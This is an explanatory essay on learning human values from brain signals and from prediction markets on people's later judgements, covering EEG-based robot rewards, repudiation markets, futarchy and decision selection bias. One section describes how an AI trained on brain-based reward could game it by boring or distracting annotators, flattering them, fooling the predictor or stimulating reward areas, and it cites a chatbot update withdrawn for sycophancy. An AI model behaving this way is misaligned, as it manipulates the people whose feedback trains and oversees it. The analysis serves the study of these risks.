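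Suppose an annotator, Anna, reads two answers to a question about quitting smoking. One is a warning that the first weeks are hard, and the other is a reassurance that a cigarette with coffee does little harm. She prefers the warning, which gets a reward score of 1.0 against 0.4, but her brain responds more to the reassurance, with a B of 1.0 against 0.2. Ignoring drift, training favours the warning if α is below 0.75 and the reassurance if α is above it. Whoever sets α therefore decides how much her brain response counts relative to her judgement.

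Donoso would take B from areas that respond to reward and value, such as the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Signs of confidence could also be used to give more weight to the ratings annotators were sure of, signs of surprise could flag answers that deserve a closer look, and unpleasant reactions could count against an answer. An eye tracker could show which sentence caused a reaction.

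Nobody can scan an annotator for every answer a chatbot produces in training, so a second model would have to predict B for new answers. Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity from text. These would be cheap to use, but their predictions about Anna would be based only on scans of other people.

Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session "should only increase the cost marginally". But EEG mostly picks up activity near the surface of the brain, and the ventral striatum lies deep inside. fMRI reaches the whole brain but is more expensive and less comfortable. University scanners often cost around $500 an hour, so recording 30 seconds of brain activity for each of 30,000 answers would take 250 hours and cost about $125,000. A large AI company could easily afford that. Noise is a harder problem, since predictions from the scans that Smith and colleagues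 collected were only modestly accurate, even for snacks.

Donoso hopes that brain data will show the processes behind a rating. Some of these processes are involuntary, which Donoso thinks makes the data more objective. Annotators also might not have to give as many ratings, or such precise ones. Donoso's paper is purely theoretical, so none of this has experimental support yet.

### Robots that learn from error responses

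Most existing experiments use error-related potentials, which are changes in the EEG after a person notices a mistake. The voltage dips and then rises within about half a second, whether the person made the mistake or watched a machine make it. Researchers first record EEG from people watching a robot programmed to make occasional errors. They use these recordings to train a decoder that estimates the probability, p, that a stretch of EEG contains an error response. The robot then receives a reward of 1 − p for each action, on top of any reward for completing the task.

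Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles, using recordings from 12 people. The decoder was right 70 to 90% of the time for most of them. Kim compared this arm with one that was rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions, and with one that also received hand-designed rewards for staying close to an ideal path. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

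| Stage of training | Success and collisions only | With brain signal | With hand-designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First third** | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| **Middle third** | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| **Final third** | 0% | 39% | 54% |

The brain signal clearly helped, though less than the hand-designed rewards did. However, the 12 people never saw this arm. They had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and Kim replayed their brain recordings during training. The software presumably had its own rule for when the arm had made an error, so that it could play a matching recording. If so, the arm learned that rule from a noisy signal, and could not have learned any preference that the rule left out.

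Giving the brain signal more weight doesn't always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a similar robot arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal and 37% with a weight of 0.3, but only 14% with a weight of 0.5. Kim got the best results with a weight of 0.7, the highest tested. Developers would have little evidence for choosing a weight for a chatbot.

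Decoding accuracy also varies widely. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) reviewed 13 articles and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%, all measured in laboratories. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the conference version of Kim's thesis, points out that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user.

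Even a good decoder becomes less useful as the robot improves. Suppose it recognises 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions. If the robot makes 20 errors in 100 actions, the decoder flags 16 errors and 16 correct actions, so half of its flags are false. If the robot makes only five errors in 100, the decoder flags four errors and 19 correct actions, so more than four in five flags are false. Researchers usually program robots to err in 20 to 35% of trials, which hides this problem.

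### Optical signals and image generators

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used it to decode how well a robot or game player was performing. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. Its decoders, which chose between two categories, had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

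Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward made almost no difference. The robot learned faster when the researchers instead used the signal to adjust its estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. This gain shrank when they corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the signal caused it. But they had trained the decoder using labels based on which actions a near-perfect robot would have taken, and they acknowledge that these labels might not match what the participants thought of the robot.

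*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference. Ten people looked at computer-generated images and rated each as satisfactory or not. A decoder predicted these ratings with 80.68% accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending just before the button press. The researchers had excluded trials in which people changed their rating on a second look, so the figure leaves out cases where people were unsure.

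They then had a language model rewrite the prompt and the image generator try again whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. Donoso cites this as possible early evidence for brain-based alignment, but no model's weights changed, so neither the language model nor the image generator learned anything lasting. The researchers also compared the final images only with the first attempts. Rewriting the prompt a few times without any EEG might have improved the images too, and people could have reported their dissatisfaction directly by pressing a button.

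### Brain signals against button presses

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from five people watching a program play simple games. The program learned 2.25 times faster with their error responses as feedback than without feedback. A decoder trained on a game of catching eggs also worked on a maze. Given the brain responses to one wrong move and one right move, it identified the wrong one about 81% of the time.

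To argue against using buttons for feedback, Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press one key for each right move in the maze and another for each wrong one. With a move every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly marked 53% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, even after the researchers excluded those who had responded to fewer than half of the moves. The decoder identified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones from EEG recordings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the workers were anonymous and at home, while the EEG volunteers were in a laboratory. The workers also said they would have liked more time, which annotators reading a chatbot's answers can have.

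In a more direct comparison, *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023), three people trained a simulated robot through EEG and three others trained it by pressing "y" or "n". The researchers found the results comparable, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. A green arrow showed participants the correct direction before each move, so they only had to check whether the robot followed it and needed no preference of their own.

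Some studies leave out the problem of decoding error responses. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) trained a program to interpret imagined hand movements but assumed that it would detect error responses perfectly.

Donoso quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and colleagues, who sensibly say that brain data is worth using when it costs less than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information. None of these experiments met either condition, because their participants could all have pressed a button instead. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people with severe paralysis, who may not be able to press one, but tested it only on healthy volunteers.

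### Learning the brain's own objectives

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, includes two proposals that bear on value learning. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data so that they represent the world more as people do. A system that groups situations as people do might learn a new rule from a few examples and apply it sensibly in unfamiliar cases. This could help it understand what Anna means by "cutting down", but it would still need to find out whether she wants to cut down.

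The other proposal is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning processes work to reduce. Researchers could apply inverse reinforcement learning, compare species, or train artificial networks on different objectives and see which come to resemble the brain. The results might explain why people learn to seek food, company and approval. But a person can reject what her brain learned to pursue, as Anna may when she decides to stop smoking.

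Mineault and colleagues accept that copying human brains would copy human faults, including bias and a readiness for war. They recommend copying only beneficial properties, such as cooperation. Choosing these requires a view about which properties are good, which brain data alone can't supply, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Mineault and colleagues describe many of their own proposals as embryonic.

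### Reactions that come before reflection

An error response is over within a second, and even Zhang's decoder used only the moments before a rating. The recording therefore can't reflect what Anna would conclude after checking a fact or talking to a friend. Donoso sees an advantage in some of these responses being automatic, because people have less chance to filter them. This is mostly a drawback for finding considered preferences, since the filtering may include second thoughts, and a reward signal may reflect what people want more than what they approve of. fMRI could record a longer evaluation and include brain areas involved in self-control, but it would still cover minutes instead of weeks, and its results can vary between sessions.

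A fast signal could still help if it prompted people to think again. Suppose Anna approves an answer about nicotine patches, but her EEG shows an error response as she reads the dose. She may have sensed a mistake without stopping to work out what it was. Developers could show her the answer again and keep her second rating. A false alarm would take up a minute of her time, whereas in Donoso's formula it would change what the chatbot learned. Donoso's suggestion of weighting ratings by confidence has a similar advantage, because the annotator still decides the direction of each judgement.

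### Earning the signal without being helpful

Kim's formula gives a robot almost the full reward whenever the person watching doesn't react. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes similar systems that treat every action as correct until an error response appears. But people also fail to react when they aren't paying attention. Achanccaray and colleagues describe experiments in which boredom and mental arithmetic weakened the error response. A capable system could therefore increase its reward by boring or distracting people, without making fewer mistakes.

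Rewarding an AI system for giving people pleasure encourages it to flatter them. Chatbots already learn some flattery from ordinary ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Donoso's B would also add a reward for immediate approval, and people can't withhold a response in the striatum the way they can withhold a thumbs-up.

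Software can also learn to stimulate the brain through the senses. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a computer model of a monkey's visual cortex to design images that activated cells there more strongly than natural images did. Their work targeted vision rather than reward, but a chatbot trained to raise a predicted B would search for effective text in much the same way. It might also find text that raised the prediction without affecting anyone's brain, just as the scores in Wu's experiment kept rising even though the answers got no better. A machine with physical access to people could stimulate their reward areas directly, as researchers once did with electrodes.

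The penalty for drift limits this kind of search, and developers could scan new people to check that the predictions still held. New scans would reveal text that fools only the predictor, but not flattery, which produces a real brain response. To detect flattery, developers would have to ask people later whether the answers had served them well. Experiments with robot arms provide little evidence about this danger, because an arm that moves a can cannot flatter anyone.

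### Whose brains, and on what terms

These experiments had few participants, and most were young. Zhang's ten participants were 21.5 years old on average, and the 21 in Santaniello's study were between 19 and 27. Ordinary annotators don't represent humanity either, but a company can recruit them anywhere with an internet connection. The equipment also limits who can take part, since standard EEG caps make poor contact through thick, curly hair, and dark hair and skin absorb the light that fNIRS needs. Donoso expects richer regions to supply most of the data, but hopes that mechanisms common to all human brains will partly make up for this. People who share a reward mechanism can still have different preferences, however, and the model that Smith and colleagues fitted to one group's brains worked poorly on another group.

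Consent is also harder to give for a brain recording than for a rating. Donoso presents it as an advantage that later discoveries could make it possible to extract new signals from old recordings. Anna would therefore be agreeing to reveal things that nobody can list yet. Removing her name would not make the recording anonymous, because patterns of brain activity differ enough between people to identify them. If she later changed her mind, the company could delete her recording, but deleting it would not change a model already trained on it. Donoso calls for stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought.

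Several laws already restrict the use of neural data. Since August 2024, Colorado has required companies to get consent before processing neural data that they use, or intend to use, to identify people. California's privacy law has covered neural data since January 2025 and lets people limit some uses of it. Montana and Connecticut have also adopted rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain recordings, which the company had kept for research.

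The European Union's AI Act may be a greater obstacle to scanning annotators. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble lists satisfaction among these emotions. A company that paid European annotators to wear EEG caps while a computer decoded their satisfaction might therefore be breaking the law, even if they had all agreed.

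## How a prediction market could price a considered preference

A brain response is over before Anna has time to think about her smoking. Other people can guess what she would conclude if she thought about it, and some, such as her sister or a doctor who has treated hundreds of smokers, might guess well. A prediction market rewards people for accurate guesses about future events and combines the guesses into a price. Whether the price is evidence of what Anna wants depends on the event they bet on.

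### A contract that pays a dollar

The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose one pays out if Anna's town bans smoking in its parks by the end of next year. Her colleague Ben puts the chance at 70%, so the contract is worth 70 cents to him on average. He can expect to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. When nobody wants to trade further, observers can read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

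But few people would bet on a small town's parks, and Ben can't buy unless somebody is selling. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this problem with a computer program that always quotes a price. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) explains that the program acts as a market maker when there are many traders. When there is only one, it acts as a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to how much probability they gave to what happened.

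The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson analysed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The program keeps count of q₁, q₂ and so on, the number of shares it has sold in each outcome, and calculates

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to C. At any moment, the price of outcome i is

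pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

The prices of all the outcomes add up to 1, and buying shares in one outcome raises its price and lowers the others. The market's sponsor chooses b, and the larger b is, the more shares traders must buy to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and the only outcomes are "ban" and "no ban". Before anyone trades, C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and each outcome costs 50 cents. Ben buys shares in "ban" until the price reaches 70 cents. The price formula then requires q/100 = ln(0.7/0.3), so he needs 84.7 shares. They raise C to 120.4, and he pays the difference of $51.1. If he is right about the 70% chance, the shares will pay him 0.7 × $84.7 = $59.3 on average, for an expected gain of $8.2. He would expect to gain less if he stopped sooner or went further:

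| Price at which Ben stops | Shares | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 40.5 | $22.3 | $6.1 |
| **0.70** | 84.7 | $51.1 | $8.2 |
| **0.80** | 138.6 | $91.6 | $5.4 |

Ben therefore does best by moving the price to the probability he believes. If the ban passes, he makes a profit of 100 ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.6. If it doesn't, he loses 100 ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.1. The next trader starts from Ben's price and profits only by improving on it. The sponsor pays for the total improvement from the first price to the last, so it can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade.

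### Forecasting an event without valuing it

Ben would buy even if he hated the ban, because he thinks it will happen, and the price could reach 70 cents even if every trader felt as he does. The price is evidence of what the council will do. It may also be indirect evidence of what voters want, but only as far as their wishes affect the council.

Hanson made this separation of beliefs from values the basis of a system of government. *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might include health, leisure and the environment as well as income. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare. The slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines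 values and information, and that he wanted to reform how it handles information "but leave the value part alone".

Futarchy is therefore little help to an AI trying to learn values. Traders could estimate how much leisure a shorter working week would create, but voters would first have to decide how much to value leisure. A market can inform value learning only if traders are forecasting a human judgement, such as Anna's verdict on a decision after she has had time to think about it.

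### Repudiation markets

Hanson proposed a market of this kind in *Repudiation Markets*. Sometimes one person must choose for another who can't weigh in because they are unconscious, too far away or too young, or there is no time. Hanson would prefer that people approve a procedure in advance, but small children can't do that. He suggests betting on whether the person will later repudiate the choice. The decision-maker could reject any option with a high estimated chance of repudiation, or compare many options and choose the one with the lowest.

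One commenter described having his daughter vaccinated while she screamed and cried, and telling her that one day she would be glad not to have rubella. Suppose she is two and her father can consult two markets. One contract pays $1 if, at 18, she rejects his decision to vaccinate her, with all bets refunded if he doesn't vaccinate her. The other pays $1 if, at 18, she rejects his decision not to vaccinate her, with all bets refunded if he does. If the first contract trades at 4 cents and the second at 25 cents, he should vaccinate her. Her wish to escape the needle affects the prices only if traders expect her to hold the vaccination against him 16 years later.

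These prices reflect some of the extrapolation that a survey or a brain scan leaves out. Traders estimate what a two-year-old is likely to think about rubella once she understands the disease, so nobody has to ask her or scan her brain for an opinion. Traders who project their own opinions onto her lose money if they are wrong.

Her verdict at 18 may still not be her considered preference, because she might never have thought about vaccines or might have heard a false rumour about them the week before. The contract could instead pay according to what she says after a day of reading and questioning doctors. For Anna, it could pay $1 if, after a month with accurate figures, she says that her AI assistant should have left her cigarettes where they were. Somebody would have to make sure that the reflection took place, since otherwise the exchange couldn't settle the contract.

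Choosing the option with the lowest chance of repudiation can favour options that stop the person from repudiating them. Raising a child to believe that questioning their parents is a sin would score very well. An option that killed the child would score best of all, unless the contract counted death as repudiation. The person's later judgement is a good test of a choice only if the choice leaves them able and free to judge it, and a low contract price doesn't show whether it does.

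### What future people will endorse

The same idea can extend to people who aren't born yet. In *Who/What Should Get Votes?*, Hanson discusses a suggestion by the economist Alex Tabarrok that a futarchy's measure of welfare should include predictions of how future generations will define welfare. For example, official welfare could be 2% of next year's welfare plus 98% of welfare as people will define it a year from now. Repeating the rule each year gives weights of 2%, 1.96%, 1.92% and so on, so about half the total weight falls on the first 34 years. Each year's population could change the definition, and traders would have an incentive to predict the changes.

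Hanson adds that the measure could give weight to preferences that people in the past expressed about the future, or to what animals would say if humans one day enabled them to talk. Paul Christiano has suggested a more practical approach of subsidising markets on future surveys. For example, traders could bet on whether people in 2045 will say that their predecessors did too much or too little about climate change.

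A commenter asked Hanson who would collect the winnings, since most of the traders would be dead. They could sell their contracts to younger traders before then, but tying up money for decades is still expensive. If savings earn 4% a year, $1 in 16 years is worth 53 cents today. Even traders who were certain that the daughter would repudiate the decision wouldn't pay more than that for a contract on her verdict, so this discount alone could make a risky choice look safe.

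Exchanges could fix this by paying interest on what traders hold. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, a paper from February 2026, tested the idea with 100 market sessions for each combination of horizon and interest. Without interest, final prices in markets with a two-year horizon missed the true probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points in short-horizon markets. Interest removed nearly all of the difference. But a childhood lasts much longer than two years, and the cost of waiting grows with the horizon.

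Future people will know things that people today don't, but they won't necessarily have reflected more. Their values will also depend partly on decisions made now, so a government could do well on a future survey by changing what schoolchildren learn to approve of. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this problem in principle, because it is defined by what people would want under better conditions for thinking, regardless of what their descendants come to want.

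### Markets that pay out on only one choice

The father needed two contracts with refunds because he can make only one of the two choices for his daughter. Markets with such refunds are called conditional markets, and *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson from 2002, shows how to build them from ordinary contracts. One contract pays $1 if the father vaccinates her, and another pays $1 if he vaccinates her and she later rejects the decision. Somebody who trades four of the first for 100 of the second is betting at 4 cents that she will reject a vaccination. If he doesn't vaccinate her, both contracts are worthless and neither side gains or loses from the swap. The logarithmic rule suits such bets because trading on whether she would reject a vaccination doesn't change the estimated chance that he will vaccinate her.

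The slides list a problem that Hanson calls decision selection bias. A conditional price estimates what will happen if people make a certain choice, which may differ from what the choice will cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a medical example. In a given year, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die as people with low levels, mostly because they tend to be thinner, richer and healthier in other ways. A trader should therefore pay less for a contract on a stranger's death if it is conditional on the stranger having high vitamin D, even if the vitamin has no effect.

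The effect can be large. Suppose an AI system uses a prediction market to estimate which policies people will approve of later, and traders bet on approval ratings from 0 to 100. Approval averages 80 in good times and 40 in bad times, whatever the government does. Good and bad times are equally likely, and the government adopts a certain policy in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times.

| | Chance of good times | Chance of bad times | Expected approval |
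|---|---|---|---|
| **If the government adopts the policy** | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = **76** |
| **If it rejects the policy** | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = **44** |

The market prices would be 76 with the policy and 44 without it. Both forecasts would be correct, but the AI would be wrong to conclude that people will be glad of the policy, because it has no effect. Even a policy that lowered approval by 30 points would look slightly better than doing nothing, at 46 against 44.

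The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* illustrates a general version of this model with a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but if people approve such things only when the economy is strong, traders should expect the country to do well if it builds one. The error can also go the other way. A bailout that would soften a recession may look harmful, because governments pass bailouts when a recession is coming.

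AI forecasters have the same difficulty. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was 62% if the US legislated a pause in training frontier AI by the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't. The model put the chance of a pause at 1.5%, and reasoned that only a severe shock could make Congress pass one so quickly. The 62% estimate reflected that shock rather than a belief that a pause would cause disasters.

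FutureSearch, a forecasting company, now tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. It limits the method to cases where one known person supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants fit these conditions. A pause in AI training doesn't, and the company says it hasn't fixed that example. A parent's decision about a vaccination fits them well.

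### The dispute over whether markets can avoid the bias

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already described this bias in general terms in 2015, with an example about a presidential election, and Dynomight had raised it in 2022. In the new post, Dynomight argued against a common defence, that the bias disappears if officials promise to do whatever the market price favours.

Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that the side is heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher price and cancels bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads by one percentage point. But if traders may discover which side B lands on before the market closes, a contract on B is nearly free of risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the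 organiser will toss it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will toss A instead and traders who bet on B will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, and promised to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the close. Traders soon bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. That price is reasonable, since a contract on B would be worth about 93 cents if traders expected the market to pick the wrong coin one time in ten.

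Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and the decision depends on that information. Once Bailey had revealed coin B's type, the coin's price would reflect its real chance of heads, and an organiser who looked only at the final prices would pick the better coin. In the approval example, if everyone knew on the day of the decision that times were good, both contracts would trade at 80, and if everyone knew times were bad, both would trade at 40. An AI that read the prices then would correctly find no difference between them.

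Dynomight had already proposed a harder version without a fixed closing date, which Hanson's post also answered. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's type. The reveal therefore comes first half the time, and before then a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organiser tosses B, even though it is the worse coin by a point. Hanson accepted that prices would be wrong in this case too. To fix this, he proposed holding a new market at each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option beside the two coins.

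*Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, recommends more generally that people with inside information about the decision be free to trade on it, and that everyone know exactly when the decision will be made. Hanson also plotted many possible relationships between a company's value with and without its chief executive, and found that the bias rarely changed whether keeping the executive looked better than removing them.

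*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this, arguing that traders can create the bias on their own. If they all believe that the market approves bronze bulls only in good times, a trader who expects good times will bet on the approval contract, which pushes up its price, makes approval more likely and so confirms the belief. But the essay's mathematics assumes this link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how people trade. Hanson has the better argument when traders have already acted on what they know by the time the market closes, because the decision then reveals nothing that isn't already in the price. When traders are still holding information back, the essay's objection stands, and it could easily apply to thinly traded questions about one person's later opinion.

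There is little evidence from real decisions. The essay cites conditional markets at Ford, in which employees bet on how customers would like car features if the company tested them. Low-priced features did much worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders assumed a feature must have some merit if managers chose to test it. But selection bias alone would have made the forecasts accurate for the features Ford tested, and these forecasts were too high. Ford may also have cancelled some of the bets. In a lighter experiment on Manifold, traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors. They beat a single opponent by four rounds to three, which could easily be luck.

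### Second markets and random decisions

In January 2026, Scott Alexander proposed a different fix in *Mantic Monday*. He would add a second set of markets in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. In the approval example, there is an equal chance that both conditional contracts will trade at 80 or both at 40 by that day. The second markets would therefore price each at 60 today, and the false 32-point difference would disappear.

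In Alexander's example of an election, one party would raise economic growth by three percentage points more than the other. A possible oil discovery would help both the economy and the weaker party's chances, so the ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points. The second markets show the full three-point gap. Alexander admits that the method fails if something that influences voters is still missing from prices on the last day. Hanson added a link to the proposal without endorsing it.

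Scientists usually separate causes from correlations by randomising, and markets can too. If the government tossed a coin to decide 5% of cases but traders bet on all cases together, the gap between 76 and 44 would shrink only from 32 points to 30.4. Traders would need separate contracts for the coin-toss cases, both of which would trade at 60. Hanson suggests a less demanding scheme in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the policies it would otherwise have adopted. A commenter asked whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the random rejection. They would, because the ordinary rejection contract would rise only from 44 to about 45.5. A contract on random rejections alone would trade at 76, the same as the adoption contract, because the two groups of cases would have the same mix of good and bad times.

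Another reason to randomise is that always choosing the option with the highest price can reward lying, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains. Suppose Ben trades last, and b is again 100. Option A trades at 0.30, but he knows that its true chance of success is 0.60. Option B trades at 0.65, which is correct. If he moves A to 0.60, the organiser chooses B and cancels his bet on A. If he moves A to 0.66, the organiser chooses A, the worse option, and Ben gains about $18 on average.

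This incentive disappears if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payouts are larger for the less likely ones. But the organiser must then sometimes carry out an option that looks bad. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that making this rare exposes the organiser to large losses. If an option has a 1% chance, a bet that would normally win $10 has to win $1,000. Dynomight offers a proof that no payout formula will make people bid their true beliefs if the exchange always cancels the bets when the price ends too low. Randomising works because a low price no longer always cancels the bets.

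Randomising is also hard to defend when the choices concern someone's life. Few parents would roll a die to decide whether to vaccinate their daughter, even if doing so would improve the forecasts for other people's children. An AI could more easily randomise small, reversible choices, such as which of two reminders to show Anna, and later ask her which she was glad of.

### Whose money moves the price

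Ben could move the price to 0.70 because he had $51 to spend. Somebody with $22 could have moved it only to 0.60, however sure they were. Prediction markets give more weight to the beliefs of people who bet more, and rich people can bet more.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each commits. Suppose nine people bet $100 each and think Anna has a 40% chance of deciding to quit smoking, while a tenth bets $2,100 and puts the chance at 80%. The unweighted average is 44%, but the price is 68%. The price is right on average if traders' errors, weighted by money, cancel out. Traders don't have to resemble the people whose behaviour they forecast; the tenth might be a doctor who has treated hundreds of smokers. But traders may judge others by themselves. If most of the money belonged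 to people who had never smoked, and they all assumed that quitting was easy, the price would be too high.

In ordinary markets, wealth gives more weight to people's wants rather than to their beliefs. If a pharmacy auctioned its last box of nicotine patches, a rich man who was mildly curious about them might bid $60 and beat Anna, who badly needs them but can spare only $20. An AI that measured how much people want things by what they offer to pay would conclude that he wants the patches three times as much as she does. This is a serious problem for learning values from ordinary prices, and it would remain even if every buyer were perfectly informed.

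A market on people's later judgements can prevent wealth from giving anyone's values extra weight. Its contract could pay according to how many of 1,000 randomly chosen residents favour the park ban after studying it for a weekend, with each resident counting once. A rich smoker who bet against the ban out of dislike for it would lose money if most of them favoured it. Hanson relies on such losses to drive out people who know little. If the contract takes 16 years to pay, however, those losses come slowly, and someone who got rich selling cars can afford to keep making bad bets about other people's children for a long time.

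Wealthy traders are more dangerous when an AI or a government acts on the price, because they may accept a loss on the bet to get the decision they want. Suppose the true chance that residents will favour the ban is 50%, and a tobacco company wants to push the price of "against" to 0.90. With b at 100, doing so costs the company $51 on average if nobody trades against it. Raising b to a million would increase the expected cost to about $511,000, but the sponsor would then risk losing up to $693,000. The main protection is that other traders can profit by correcting the price.

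Conditional markets weaken this protection. A trader who bids down a rival option until the organiser rejects it gets all their money back. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports online experiments in which people manipulated prices when they traded alone, could move the price far enough and knew that the price would determine the decision. Manipulation vanished when there was a second trader. That is encouraging, though participants in an experiment have much less at stake than a company bidding for a contract.

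Random payouts can make the imbalance worse. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical official who usually hires the contractor with the higher market price, but the bets count in only 1% of cases. By the essay's formula, a bad contractor could risk up to about 158 times the value of the job to prop up its own price and still expect to break even. An honest trader who bet against it would have to tie up a similar sum and rarely collect anything.

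Organisations that run on cryptocurrency have begun to use futarchy, measuring welfare by the price of their own token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a proposal's "pass" contract trade above its "fail" contract without the proposal adding comparable value. Its remedies include having human reviewers decide which proposals may go to the market, so an AI that used such markets to learn what people want would still depend on the reviewers' judgement.

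## Paying out bets on a reflection that never takes place

A contract on what Anna will say after a month of thinking can't pay out unless she spends the month thinking. Most people will never think that long about most subjects. A bet on what they would want if they knew more is therefore a bet on a counterfactual, which no event can settle. Coherent extrapolated volition adds conditions that nobody could arrange, such as humanity having matured together for longer.

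Anyone who runs such a market therefore has to pay out bets based on something that does happen. The price is evidence of what people would want after reflection only to the extent that this event resembles that reflection.

### Judging one question in twenty

A trusted judge or panel could do the reflecting. Careful deliberation is expensive, so after betting closes the panel might draw a few questions by lottery and deliberate only on those. The exchange would refund all other bets. Ben doesn't know which questions the panel will draw, so he has a reason to be accurate on every one. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a reward for accuracy still favours honesty when there is only a small chance that anyone will apply it. For example, researchers could collect honest forecasts of whether ten studies would replicate, as long as they might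 repeat at least one.

A small chance of payment gives people little reason to work hard, though. If Ben would make $10 on average from a bet that the panel was certain to judge, he would make only 50 cents if it judged one question in 20. The organiser can restore the $10 by multiplying all stakes and payouts by 20. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, Ben correctly puts the chance that it will pay $1 at 60%, and he buys 100 of them:

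| | Panel judges every question | Panel judges 1 in 20, stakes multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben's stake** | $50 | $1,000 |
| **Chance that he wins that amount** | 60% | 3% |
| **Chance that he loses it** | 40% | 2% |
| **Chance of a refund** | 0% | 95% |
| **Average profit** | $10 | $10 |
| **Standard deviation** | $49 | $223 |

His average profit is the same, since 3% of $1,000 minus 2% of $1,000 is $10, but his results vary more than four times as much. Even if he made the same bet on 100 questions, he would lose money overall about 32% of the time if the panel judged only five of them, compared with about 2% if it judged them all. He would also have to put up $100,000 instead of $5,000 until the draw, so random audits give rich traders an advantage.

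*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) describes an "audit lottery" for markets too small to cover a judge's fee. In its example, traders have $10 in the market, the judge charges $5, and the rules cap judging costs at 10% of the traders' money. The market would need $50, so the organiser gambles the $10 for a roughly one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If the gamble succeeds, every contract becomes five times as valuable and the judge starts work; if it fails, every contract is worthless. Traders who dislike the risk can insure themselves by betting on the other side of the lottery.

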